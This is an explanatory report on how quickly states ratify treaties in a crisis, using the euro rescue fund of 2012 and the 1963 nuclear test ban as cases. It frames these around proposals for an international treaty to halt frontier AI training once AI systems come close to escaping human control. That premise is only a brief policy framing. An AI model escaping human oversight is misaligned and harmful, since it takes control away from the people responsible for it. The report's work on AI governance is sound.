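# How quickly states have ratified international agreements under crisis pressure

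## What ratification involves and where the time goes

Ratification is the act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding. It often takes years, and some signed treaties are never ratified, but a few times a crisis or a deadline has pushed governments to ratify within months or even weeks. Those cases bear on a debate over whether states should ratify a halt to training the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in advance, or can count on ratifying one quickly once the danger is evident.

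The Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes the advance option, in which signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree now to stop potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI systems come too close to escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, developed the idea alongside a review of other proposals made since 2023. In the version that the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises, the duty to halt would not apply until AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. Waiting instead of agreeing in advance spares governments a commitment they may never need, but it works only if they can agree and ratify a text faster than the danger grows. Past crises are the nearest thing to evidence on how fast they can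 do so.

### From negotiation to domestic law

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set emissions targets for industrialised countries, is a convenient example because it went through every stage of treaty-making slowly.

Government delegations negotiate the text. Disagreement between states is the obvious cause of delay at this stage, but careless negotiating also causes problems later, during ratification. *The Post-Agreement Negotiation Process* (Spector and Korula, 1992) collects earlier research on why ratification stalls. The causes include vague wording, conflict with existing national law, and a lack of preparatory work at home. One remedy in that research is to put members of parliament on the negotiating delegation.

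The negotiators then adopt the text. The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines adoption as the formal act that settles the form and content of a proposed treaty. Negotiators adopted the Kyoto text in December 1997. Next, the depositary (the government or organisation that keeps the treaty and records who has joined it) prepares the original and certified copies and announces when states may sign. States could sign Kyoto from 16 March 1998 to 15 March 1999, according to a United Nations handbook on final clauses (the closing articles that govern how states join a treaty).

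When a state signs a treaty, it endorses the text but usually does not yet take on its obligations. Until it ratifies, its only duty is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Under the rules in the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister may sign without further papers, and anyone else needs written authority from one of the three. Governments can complete these formalities in days, so a long delay before signing is more likely to reflect reluctance than procedure.

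Much of the time tends to go to parliamentary approval, the domestic vote that permits a government to bind the state. Some countries require no vote, others a simple majority in one chamber, and others a supermajority or the consent of two chambers. In the United States, a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. In Belgium, it needs the approval of both federal chambers and three regional governments.

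*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson, 2011) tested whether such differences matter, using more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Both sides ratified about half of these treaties within two years. Greater legal hurdles lengthened the wait. Wider political constraints on the leader, such as a legislature controlled by an opposing party, did so only under some conditions. Ratification came sooner where political systems were open and predictable, and where governments were better able to foresee obstacles to ratification before they signed. The last finding is relevant to crises because a government that signs in a hurry has less time to find out what its own parliament, or its partner's, will accept.

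A treaty can also stall for reasons that have little to do with its content. Japan took six years to ratify the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to one account that Spector and Korula cite, the delay came from competing business and political scandals, above all the Lockheed affair, which halted substantive parliamentary work. Outside pressure eventually helped move the treaty forward, as Japan faced stricter rules on nuclear fuel exports and risked attending the treaty's review conference only as an observer. Elsewhere, full parliamentary agendas, administrative work, and the need for new laws or public spending slow ratification. Delay also leads to more delay, because it gives ministries and industries that dislike a treaty time to organise against it.

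A favourable vote does not bind the state internationally. The government must still ratify the treaty. The head of state, head of government or foreign minister signs a short document, which the state then deposits with the treaty's depositary. According to the United Nations handbook, there is generally no time limit between signature and ratification, so a government can delay ratifying an approved treaty indefinitely unless its own law forbids it. The paperwork need not delay a willing government, since the UN Secretary-General, depositary for more than 550 treaties, may accept a faxed or emailed copy if the original follows as soon as possible. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

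Entry into force is the date from which a treaty binds the states that have joined it. The date depends on a clause in the treaty and on how many other states, or which ones, have ratified, so no single government controls it. The Kyoto Protocol did not enter into force until 2005, and its emissions targets were not binding on any state before then.

Finally, states need domestic law to carry out the treaty. Spector and Korula place this rule-making after ratification and expect it to reopen negotiation among the interested parties at home. Some governments legislate first, and the United Nations handbook lists time for legislation as one reason for separating signature from ratification. These governments may seem slower to ratify than those that legislate afterwards, but they can comply from the first day, while the others may for a time have a treaty obligation that no domestic authority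 can enforce.

### How the entry-into-force clause sets the pace

If a treaty doesn't say how it enters into force, every negotiating state must consent before it does. This default comes from Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies the rules of treaty-making. According to the United Nations handbook on final clauses, the default has never governed a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is hard to achieve. States sometimes write the same rule into a treaty. The Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union (EU), needed ratification by all its signatories, and trouble in Denmark, France and the United Kingdom was enough to delay it.

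Most treaties set a fixed number instead. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court required 60 ratifications and the tobacco control convention 40, while a 1956 convention on slavery required only two. Other treaties also set conditions on which states must be among them. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is stricter, requiring ratification by all 44 states that it lists by name.

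An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Ten states sign a treaty on the same day to limit production of a chemical. States A to G each make 3 per cent of world output and ratify after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11 months. State H makes 30 per cent and ratifies after 15 months. State I makes 35 per cent and ratifies after 24 months. State J makes the remaining 14 per cent and ratifies after five years.

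| Rule in the treaty | Month in which states meet it | Share of output in ratifying states |
|---|---|---|
| All ten signatories | 60 | 100% |
| Any six states | 8 | 18% |
| At least six states with 55% of output | 24 | 86% |

The ten governments behave identically in each row. Under the fixed number, the treaty takes effect early but covers less than a fifth of production. Under the weighted share, it covers a substantial share of production from its first day, but it can't take effect until a large producer ratifies. The unanimous rule gives state J a veto. If a crisis had led H and I to ratify in the first month, states would have met both the fixed and the weighted rule in month 5, but the unanimous rule would still have taken five years.

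Many treaties add a waiting period of thirty days to twelve months after the last necessary ratification. This gives governments time to pass legislation and the depositary time to notify everyone. Even if every government wants to move faster, they cannot shorten the wait unless they agree to apply the treaty early.

The United Nations handbook says that requiring ratification by particular states normally delays a treaty's entry into force, as the Kyoto Protocol illustrates. The United States signed but never ratified it, so the other industrialised countries could reach the required 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions only with Russia, which ratified in late 2004.

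### Applying a treaty before it is in force

States can avoid some of this delay by provisionally applying a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force for them. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. Unless they have agreed otherwise, a state can end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The United Nations Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013) recounts that the article's drafters began from the practice of provisional "entry into force". The conference that concluded the Convention changed this to "application", which distinguishes a treaty that states are carrying out from one that has entered into force.

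According to the *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), provisional application creates a legally binding obligation that states must perform in good faith, unless they have agreed otherwise. The guide was produced by the International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law. The Commission takes no position on whether states should apply treaties provisionally, but it lists urgency among the situations where doing so is useful. It also says that provisional application does not replace entry into force or allow states to bypass domestic procedures. It therefore offers little to a country whose constitution requires a parliamentary vote before the government takes on such obligations.

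The EU and the United Kingdom signed their trade agreement on 30 December 2020 and began applying it provisionally two days later, on 1 January 2021. They extended the original deadline for the remaining steps and took until the end of April to complete them. Syria declared that it would provisionally apply the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the convention has no clause allowing this, and no party objected.

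The weakness of provisional application is that a state can normally end it by giving notice, whereas a state that has ratified must follow the treaty's own rules on withdrawal. This may be tolerable for a few months in a trade agreement. It is a bigger problem where each state accepts a burdensome restraint only because it expects the others to keep to theirs.

### Four intervals for comparing cases

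"How long did ratification take?" has no single answer, because the clock can start and stop at several points. Four intervals make the historical cases comparable:

1. Crisis to agreed text. This measures diplomacy, and it can be very short if a draft or an older treaty is already at hand.
2. Text to signature. Preparing the documents and arranging a ceremony account for part of it. Since a treaty may stay open for a year or more, the interval ends on the day signing begins.
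3. Signature to ratification by the pivotal states. A pivotal state is one without which the agreement cannot enter into force or cannot achieve its purpose. Domestic politics mostly determines this interval.
4. Signature to entry into force. This adds the effect of the entry-into-force clause and any waiting period.

In the cases below, ratification counts as fast if all the pivotal states complete it within twelve months of signature. A state that accedes never signs, so its twelve months have to be counted from the crisis or from its decision to join.

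Either the third or the fourth interval can be the longer one. Suppose that H and I are the pivotal states in the invented chemical treaty, since together they make 65 per cent of the output. If any six ratifications are enough, the treaty enters into force in month 8, but the second pivotal state does not ratify until month 24. If every state must ratify, H and I have still both ratified by month 24, but the treaty takes another three years to enter into force because of state J. Reporting only the date of entry into force would make the pivotal states look faster than they were in the first case and slower in the second.

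Real treaties show similar gaps. The Kyoto Protocol opened for signature about three months after its text was adopted, then took nearly seven years to enter into force. The EU and the United Kingdom began applying their trade agreement within two days of signing it, while ratification took months. President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, the year it opened for signature, but according to Haftel and Thompson he could not find the 67 votes he needed in the Senate. The United States is one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, which has still not happened.

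## The euro rescue treaty of 2012

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM) is a fund in Luxembourg that lends to countries using the euro when they can't borrow affordably elsewhere. The seventeen states that then used the euro created it by treaty during a debt crisis, and the treaty entered into force on 27 September 2012, less than eight months after they signed it. This is fast by the twelve-month measure, but the same governments had signed an earlier version and dropped it.

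A country in difficulty applies to the ESM for help. According to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2012), the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) first assess whether the trouble endangers the euro area, whether the country can sustain its debts, and how much money it needs. The ESM's Board of Governors, made up of the members' finance ministers, then decides whether to help. Any loan comes with economic conditions. Members subscribed capital of 700 billion euros, according to RTTNews' *European Stability Mechanism Treaty Signed*. They agreed to pay in 80 billion and supply the rest if called on, which allowed the ESM to lend up to 500 billion.

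According to the preamble of the treaty text (European Stability Mechanism, 2026), the reason for lending is that trouble in some euro countries may threaten the financial stability of the whole euro area. When governments signed this text, they had been dealing with such trouble for almost two years, using instruments they could set up much faster than a treaty.

### Emergency loans and a temporary fund

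Greece asked for financial aid on 23 April 2010. The other euro states offered it coordinated loans from their own budgets, and each government needed authority under its own law to lend. Germany's act authorising the loans is dated 7 May, fourteen days after the request. The German legislature shortened its normal stages to pass the act that quickly, as parliaments would again for the EU–UK trade agreement of 2020. Opponents asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the loans, and the court refused, also on 7 May.

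By then, governments were preparing for other countries to need help. On 11 May, the EU's Council of ministers created a small emergency fund by regulation, using powers the EU already had, so no state had to ratify anything. Most of the money was to come from a second fund, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF), a company in Luxembourg that sold bonds and lent the proceeds to euro states in difficulty. The euro states guaranteed the bonds in proportion to their shares in the ECB. Germany passed its guarantee law on 22 May, and the states founded the company on 7 June, 45 days after the Greek request.

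Governments set up the EFSF quickly, partly because it required little international law. It rested on an intergovernmental agreement and on guarantees that national legislatures could approve much as they approve other financial commitments. Its founders also limited its life to three years, which made it easier to accept but meant that they would need a replacement by mid-2013.

Changing the EFSF took longer than creating it. On 21 July 2011, with markets still tense, the euro area's leaders agreed to make the fund's full 440 billion euros available for lending and to let it buy government bonds. Every euro state had to approve the change. Germany's law followed on 9 October, and by 11 October only Slovakia was left. Its prime minister, Iveta Radičová, had made the vote a test of confidence in her government. A party in her coalition refused to support the measure, so parliament rejected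 it and the government fell. Parliament approved the change on 13 October, after the main opposition party, Smer, agreed to support it in return for early elections.

The seventeen approvals took 84 days, which is fast for so many countries. But Slovakia, one of the smaller guarantors, was able to put the whole package in doubt because the change needed every country's consent. The Slovak opposition used the need for its votes to bring down the government, though it did not object to the fund itself, and a deadline gave it more leverage.

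### A treaty signed twice

EU leaders had agreed in principle on a permanent fund at the end of October 2010, and the euro area's finance ministers settled its general features a month later. The seventeen euro states signed a treaty on 11 July 2011. No state ever ratified it, according to Overheid.nl's *Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism (ESM)*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

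Governments, not parliaments, caused the delay by reopening the text. Ten days after the signing, the summit that enlarged the EFSF also decided that the ESM needed more instruments than its treaty provided. Governments took further decisions in December and signed a revised version on 2 February 2012. *Ratification Requirements and Present Situation in the Member States* (Novak, 2012), written for the European Parliament, lists the main changes. The new version gave the ESM financing tools similar to the EFSF's, more flexible pricing for its loans, a new timetable for paying in capital, and an urgent voting procedure. It also moved a provision on losses for private creditors from the operative articles to the preamble.

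Another change tied the ESM to the fiscal compact, a separate treaty on budget discipline that most EU states signed in March 2012. From 1 March 2013, a country could receive help under a new ESM programme only if it had ratified the compact. This gave governments a reason to ratify the compact, which was the less popular of the two treaties, but it complicated the timetable. Ireland held a referendum on the compact on 31 May 2012, and its parliament was due to vote on the ESM only afterwards.

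The pressure of a crisis leads governments to sign a treaty, but it also keeps changing what they need from the text. The abandoned treaty took more than eight months to negotiate, and its signatories considered it inadequate within ten days of signing it. Faster ratification would not have helped, because the states would then have had to amend a treaty already in force and ratify the amendments as well.

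Governments originally intended the ESM to start in mid-2013, when the EFSF's three years ran out. At the second signing, they moved the target to July 2012 and planned to run the two funds side by side for a year. The new date was therefore a political choice, and missing it would not have left the euro area without a rescue fund.

### The 90 per cent clause

Under Article 48, the ESM treaty would enter into force once states holding at least 90 per cent of the fund's capital had ratified it. Each state's share follows the ECB's capital key, which reflects population and economic output. The Kyoto Protocol had a similar condition based on states' shares of carbon dioxide emissions.

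Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain could each block the treaty alone, because each held more than a tenth of the capital. Germany was the largest contributor. By 14 September 2012, all seventeen signatories except Germany and Estonia had ratified, according to Overheid.nl's record of the revised treaty, *Treaty establishing the European stability mechanism*, but the treaty was still not in force. It took effect on 27 September, the day Germany ratified, as it had no waiting period for the original members.

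Estonia ratified the treaty a week later, on 3 October. Its Chancellor of Justice, Indrek Teder, had challenged the treaty in the Supreme Court on 12 March, arguing that the urgent voting procedure violated the constitution. The procedure allows the ESM to grant aid in an emergency without the agreement of every member, so a small country could be liable for loans it had voted against. Parliament could not approve the treaty until the court had cleared it.

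If the treaty had required unanimity, Estonia would have delayed it by only about a week. The clause was more useful for preventing a repeat of the Slovak episode. A government or opposition party in a small state had little to gain from threatening to block the ESM, because the other states could start without that state, but the clause gave no such protection against a large state.

### Ratification in France and the smaller states

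Henri Plagnol, a member of the French National Assembly, reported on the ratification bill for the Assembly's Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 February, twelve days after the treaty was signed. The Assembly debated the bill on 21 February. CVCE's *Ratification*, part of an online archive on European integration, includes both the report and the debate. France ratified the treaty on 2 April, 60 days after the signing and more than five weeks before any other state.

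Most other governments ratified close to the July target. Seven states had ratified by 1 July, and eleven of the seventeen ratified between 26 June and 1 August. The deadline seems to have made them act faster. Belgium's Senate received the treaty on 29 May and approved it nine days later, by 46 votes to 4 with 14 abstentions. Slovakia's government had yet to submit the treaty to parliament when Novak was writing in mid-June, and Slovakia ratified it on 29 June.

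Some governments completed their domestic procedures well before they ratified. Greece's parliament approved the treaty on 28 March, but Greece did not ratify until 10 May. Portugal completed its domestic procedure on 13 April and ratified on 4 July, almost twelve weeks later. The treaty could not enter into force without Germany, so ratifying before Germany did brought no practical benefit, and these delays are weak evidence of how quickly either country could have acted.

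### Ratification in Germany

The German government submitted the treaty to the Bundestag, the lower house, on 20 March. The Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, both approved it on 29 June, two days before the target date. Opponents then asked the Federal Constitutional Court to stop the president from signing the approval acts and ratifying the treaty until the court had ruled on their complaints. The court held a hearing on 10 July and gave its judgment on 12 September, 75 days after the votes.

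Germany's constitutional court had decided much faster on the Greek loans. One likely reason is that a guarantee law is easier to undo. A parliament can repeal it or let a temporary fund expire, but a ratified treaty binds the state to all the other parties. If the court had allowed ratification and later found the treaty unconstitutional, Germany would already have been committed.

The court refused to block ratification but set two conditions for it. Germany had to ensure, under international law, that the treaty could not oblige it to pay more than its stated share of the capital without its representative's agreement. It also had to ensure that the ESM's rules on secrecy and immunity would not prevent either chamber of the German legislature from receiving full information.

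The first condition concerned an ambiguity over whether the limit on each member's liability would still hold if several countries defaulted. Article 8 limited that liability to the member's portion of the capital. But members also promised "irrevocably and unconditionally" to meet capital calls, and Article 25 provided that if one member failed to pay, the ESM would make an increased call on all of them. The second condition concerned articles that protected the ESM's archives, bound its officials to professional secrecy, and gave them legal immunity.

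Rewriting these articles would have required another round of ratification in every country. Instead, representatives of all seventeen signatories met in Brussels on 27 September and agreed on an interpretative declaration, a joint statement of what the existing text means. It confirmed that no provision could lead to payments above a member's share without prior agreement, and that the secrecy rules did not prevent governments from informing their parliaments. The signatories also called both points an essential basis of their consent to be bound. Germany ratified the same day, fifteen days after the judgment.

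Novak had already written in a June note that some review of Germany's ratification was probable. Governments could expect this obstacle but could not remove it in advance, because opponents could challenge the approval acts only after the legislature had passed them.

Judging by the ratification dates, the German court case delayed the ESM by only thirteen days. Italy also held more than a tenth of the capital, so even if Germany had ratified at the start of July, the treaty could not have taken effect before Italy ratified on 14 September. The true delay may have been longer, because Italy may have seen no reason to ratify before Germany. Its Chamber of Deputies debated the treaty on 18 July, but Italy did not ratify until two days after the German judgment.

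### The amendment of Article 136

Alongside the ESM treaty, governments added a short paragraph to Article 136 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to make explicit that euro states may set up a rescue fund. The European Council, in which EU heads of state and government meet, adopted the amendment on 25 March 2011 under a simplified procedure for changes that give the EU no new powers.

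Every EU member had to approve the amendment, including the ten that did not use the euro. Slovenia ratified first, on 17 October 2011, according to Overheid.nl's *European Council Decision amending Article 136*. But rewriting the ESM treaty slowed this process too. Slovenia and Portugal had begun work on the amendment early, and Novak found that they suspended or delayed that work while waiting for the new ESM text.

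Governments aimed for the amendment to enter into force on 1 January 2013, and by mid-November 2012 all 27 members except the Czech Republic had ratified it. The Czech Senate had approved it in April 2012 by 49 votes to 9, and the Chamber of Deputies followed on 5 June by 140 votes to 18. The only domestic step left was the signature of President Václav Klaus, who opposed the rescue fund and did not sign. His successor, Miloš Zeman, signed after taking office in March 2013, and the country ratified on 23 April. The amendment entered into force on 1 May 2013, more than two years after its adoption.

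Novak had described the ESM's creation as conditional on this amendment, but the ESM treaty entered into force seven months before the amendment did. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held in the Pringle case that euro states already had the power to create such a fund and that the amendment only confirmed it. By keeping the ESM in a separate treaty among the seventeen euro states, governments had ensured that no non-euro state or single president could delay it. If they had written the fund into the EU treaties, the Czech delay alone would have pushed it into the following spring.

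### The reform that Italy has not ratified

In January 2021 the euro states, by then nineteen, agreed on a reform that would allow the ESM to lend to the Single Resolution Fund, which pays for restructuring or winding up failing banks. The reform would also strengthen the ESM's precautionary credit lines. Buti and Vignali explain in *Italy Should Ratify the ESM While it Still Can* that these credit lines allow the ESM to act before a crisis is fully visible. Governments planned for the ESM to start lending to the fund on 1 January 2022.

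The reform takes effect only when every euro state has ratified it, according to Darik News' *Парламентът одобри присъединяването ни към Европейския механизъм за стабилност*, a Bulgarian report from May 2026. Seventeen of the nineteen signatories ratified it within a year, according to the dates in Overheid.nl's *Agreement amending the Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism*. Germany did not ratify it until 19 December 2022, after again waiting for its Constitutional Court, according to FIRSTonline's *Mes, attention Italy*.

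That left Italy, where the Chamber of Deputies rejected the reform on 21 December 2023 by 184 votes to 72, with 44 abstentions. Fonte and Amante, in *Italie : Les députés votent contre la réforme du Mécanisme européen de stabilité*, reported that two of the three governing parties and the opposition Five Star Movement voted against it, while the third governing party abstained. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni feared that the reform would raise the likelihood of austerity programmes or a restructuring of Italy's debt, which exceeded 140 per cent of national output.

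The reform was still not in force in November 2026. Bulgaria adopted the euro that January and joined both the ESM treaty and the reform in June, leaving Italy the only euro state outside the reform. Bonini (2026), in *ESM*, reported that Italy's partners had suspended pressure on it to ratify until after its 2027 general election. In June, the president of the Eurogroup, where euro area finance ministers meet, called the failure to ratify a "missed opportunity", according to Agence Europe's *European Stability Mechanism officially welcomes Bulgaria*. On 9 November the ESM's managing director, Pierre Gramegna, again called for ratification, but the Italian news agency report *Mes* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor) reported no sign that Italy intended to act.

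The two ratification records allow a rough comparison of the same fund in and out of a crisis. In 2012 the median signatory ratified 153 days after the signing. For the 2021 reform, the median was 307 days, about twice as long. Italy ratified the original treaty in 225 days, when it was itself exposed to the crisis, but has held out against the reform for more than five years.

Other differences weaken the comparison. The 2012 treaty created a fund that members might soon need to borrow from, while the reform adjusts one that already exists, so a government gives up less by refusing it. Italy also had a different government. The entry-into-force rule does not explain the outcome, because Italy still holds more than a tenth of the capital and could have blocked the reform under the old 90 per cent rule as well.

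Buti and Vignali argue that the best time for Italy to ratify is when conditions are calm, because its government is stable, its banks are sound and its debt is largely under control. They may be right about the economics, but calm also makes it politically easy to postpone a decision that many voters dislike.

### How fast the ESM was

The table compares the euro area's instruments by the time each needed.

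| Instrument | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German law for the Greek loans | Greek request, 23 April 2010 | Law dated 7 May 2010 | 14 | One legislature |
| EFSF enlargement | Leaders' agreement, 21 July 2011 | Slovak approval, 13 October 2011 | 84 | All 17 euro states |
| ESM treaty | Second signing, 2 February 2012 | Entry into force, 27 September 2012 | 238 | States with 90% of the capital |
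| Article 136 amendment | Adoption, 25 March 2011 | Entry into force, 1 May 2013 | 768 | All 27 EU states |
| ESM reform | First signatures, 27 January 2021 | Not in force by 9 November 2026 | More than 2,100 | All euro states |

The treaty took effect on the day the last pivotal state ratified, so the pivotal states also took 238 days from signature to rat
ify. The result depends heavily on the starting date. The ESM took 444 days from the first signing in July 2011, which would fail the twelve-month test, and 888 days from Greece's request for aid.

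February 2012 is the fairer starting point for judging how quickly parliaments can act, since governments had dropped the July 2011 text before any state ratified it. Measured from then, ratification of the ESM treaty was fast, with seventeen countries committing themselves to large and unpopular liabilities within about eight months, two of them after constitutional challenges. The longer count of 888 days is a better measure of how quickly a crisis can produce a binding treaty. Ratification took just over a quarter of that time, and governments spent the rest recognising that they needed a permanent fund, negotiating it, and then renegotiating it.

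The euro states could take that long because other instruments were already working. Six days after the second signing, Greece asked for further emergency loans, this time from the EFSF, and the Bundestag agreed on 27 February. In the summer of 2012, while the ESM treaty was before the German court, the ECB's promise to do whatever was necessary to preserve the euro also calmed investors. The treaty entered into force 88 days after its target date, and the EFSF could lend throughout the delay.

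## The 1963 nuclear test ban and later arms treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed it on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force 66 days later, on 10 October. The European Stability Mechanism treaty took more than three times as long. The test ban took effect less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. But the three governments had been negotiating since 1958, and they finished quickly in 1963 because they left out underground tests, the issue that had divided them.

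### Test-ban talks before the crisis

Fear of radioactive fallout created the pressure for a ban. According to the US State Department's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, an American test at Bikini atoll in March 1954 was almost twice as powerful as predicted, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The following year, the Soviet Union proposed an end to testing.

The difficulty was checking that nobody cheated. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. However, an underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit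 suspicious sites. The scientists had not settled who would decide when a visit was necessary.

Formal talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and all three powers stopped testing while they negotiated. Soon afterwards, American analysts concluded from new data that earthquakes were harder to tell from explosions than the scientists had thought. The analysts had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for years. Meanwhile, the new estimates strengthened the case for more inspections.

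By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many inspections to allow each year. The United States at first wanted about 20, later treated 8 to 10 as sufficient, and was eventually willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and by the end of 1962 was again open to two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, considered inspectors spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have found his country in a weak position.

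In April 1959, President Eisenhower proposed a test ban that exempted underground tests, and Khrushchev rejected it. On 27 August 1962, the United States and the United Kingdom presented two draft treaties in Geneva, one covering all tests and the other exempting those underground. In their *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (1962), Kennedy and Macmillan preferred the full ban but pointed out that the partial one needed no on-site inspections. The American delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that his government would sign either. The partial draft was four pages long (UN, *Draft treaty*, 1962) and was presented seven weeks before the Cuban crisis began.

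### From the Cuban crisis to the Moscow talks

The crisis made both leaders more interested in an agreement but did not produce one immediately. Khrushchev refused a partial ban until the late spring of 1963, and the two sides remained a few inspections a year apart on a full ban. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a strong belief in the danger of nuclear war led states to accept international inspections under later treaties. He notes that Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war over Cuba at one in three or higher. In 1963, however, this belief was not enough to resolve the disagreement over inspections.

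Relations improved through private letters between the leaders and a speech by Kennedy on 10 June 1963, in which he called for an end to the Cold War. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government broadcast a translation of the whole speech. Both governments also had motives unrelated to Cuba. Kennedy hoped a treaty would pressure China to abandon its nuclear weapons programme, while Khrushchev wanted to isolate China diplomatically and worried that West Germany might acquire nuclear weapons. The crisis was therefore one of several causes of the treaty, and it is hard to say how much it sped up the process.

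Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, about nine months after the Cuban crisis ended, and initialled the text of the test ban on 25 July. The Soviet side also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two blocs, but the Western negotiators gave the idea little attention. The three governments signed the treaty eleven days after it was initialled, and all had ratified it 66 days after that.

The final treaty permits underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. This removed the need for inspectors and let the weapons laboratories continue their work, but it also limited what the treaty could achieve. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine.

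The treaty could enter into force without China or France because Article III, reproduced in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, required ratification only by the three states that had negotiated it. Neither country signed. China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980, while France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. Ratification by the three negotiating states was enough to end most atmospheric testing, but stopping the spread of nuclear weapons would also have required China.

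### How Kennedy won the Senate's consent

In the United States, the president sends a signed treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee usually holds hearings and decides whether to recommend it. The full Senate then debates the treaty and may attach conditions. Consent requires two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. Presidents also make binding executive agreements without a two-thirds vote, but Kennedy submitted the test ban as a treaty.

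Treaties can stall at any of these steps, even when most senators support them. *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* attributes this to scarce floor time, which presidents and senators prefer to spend on domestic laws that voters care about. A determined minority can get a treaty dropped just by threatening a debate that would take up too much of that time. In 1963, the Senate was also dealing with a railway strike, a tax cut and a civil rights bill.

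Kennedy made the test ban a priority and sent it to the Senate on 8 August, three days after the signing. In his covering message, *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963), he emphasised that the treaty prohibited only tests that the United States could itself detect. He also presented it as bipartisan, since Eisenhower, a Republican, had proposed a similar ban and both parties had supported the idea in their 1960 platforms.

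The greatest threat to the treaty came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers. In April they had argued that the United States could keep its nuclear superiority only by testing in all environments. Burr and Montford judge that the treaty would have failed if the chiefs had opposed it at the hearings. The chiefs supported it after the White House accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring.

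The committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, but Time magazine reported that several senators in the majority reserved the right to change their minds. Floor debate began on 9 September. The next day, at the suggestion of the Senate's majority and minority leaders, Kennedy gave them a letter with eight assurances (*Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, 1963). He wrote that the government would continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently", maintain strong weapons laboratories, improve its means of detecting violations and stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. Other assurances concerned Soviet troops in Cuba and the status of East Germany, neither of which the treaty covered.

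Opponents then tried to attach conditions. Senator John Tower proposed delaying the treaty until the three powers had revised it to include on-site inspections, which would have reopened the dispute that had blocked agreement for years. The Senate rejected the proposal by 76 votes to 16 on 23 September, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*. It consented to the treaty the next day by 80 votes to 19. Kennedy signed the ratification document on 7 October, and the three governments deposited their ratifications three days later.

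The campaign's effect is uncertain. *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis, recounts that Kennedy privately thought Senate approval of the treaty would be almost a miracle. But NZPA-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reports that on 29 July, a week before the signing, officials were already predicting at least 80 votes. They may have assumed that the military would not object. If so, the concessions to the Joint Chiefs probably did more than the later letter to secure the votes.

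In 1999 the Senate considered the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also bans underground tests. President Clinton offered safeguards as Kennedy had, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs spoke in favour of the treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that Senate hearings focused on whether the United States could detect cheating and keep its arsenal reliable without tests. Kennedy had avoided both questions by leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. The Senate rejected the 1996 treaty by 51 votes to 48.

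### Later treaties between the same rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, went on to sign several more treaties on nuclear arms.

| Treaty | What it limited | Signed | In force | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | Tests above ground and under water | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | 66 |
| ABM | Defences against ballistic missiles | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 | 130 |
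| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | 18 June 1979 | Never | – |
| INF | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 176 |
| START I | Long-range weapons and their warheads | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 | 1,223 |
| New START | Long-range weapons and their warheads | 8 April 2010 | 5 February 2011 | 303 |

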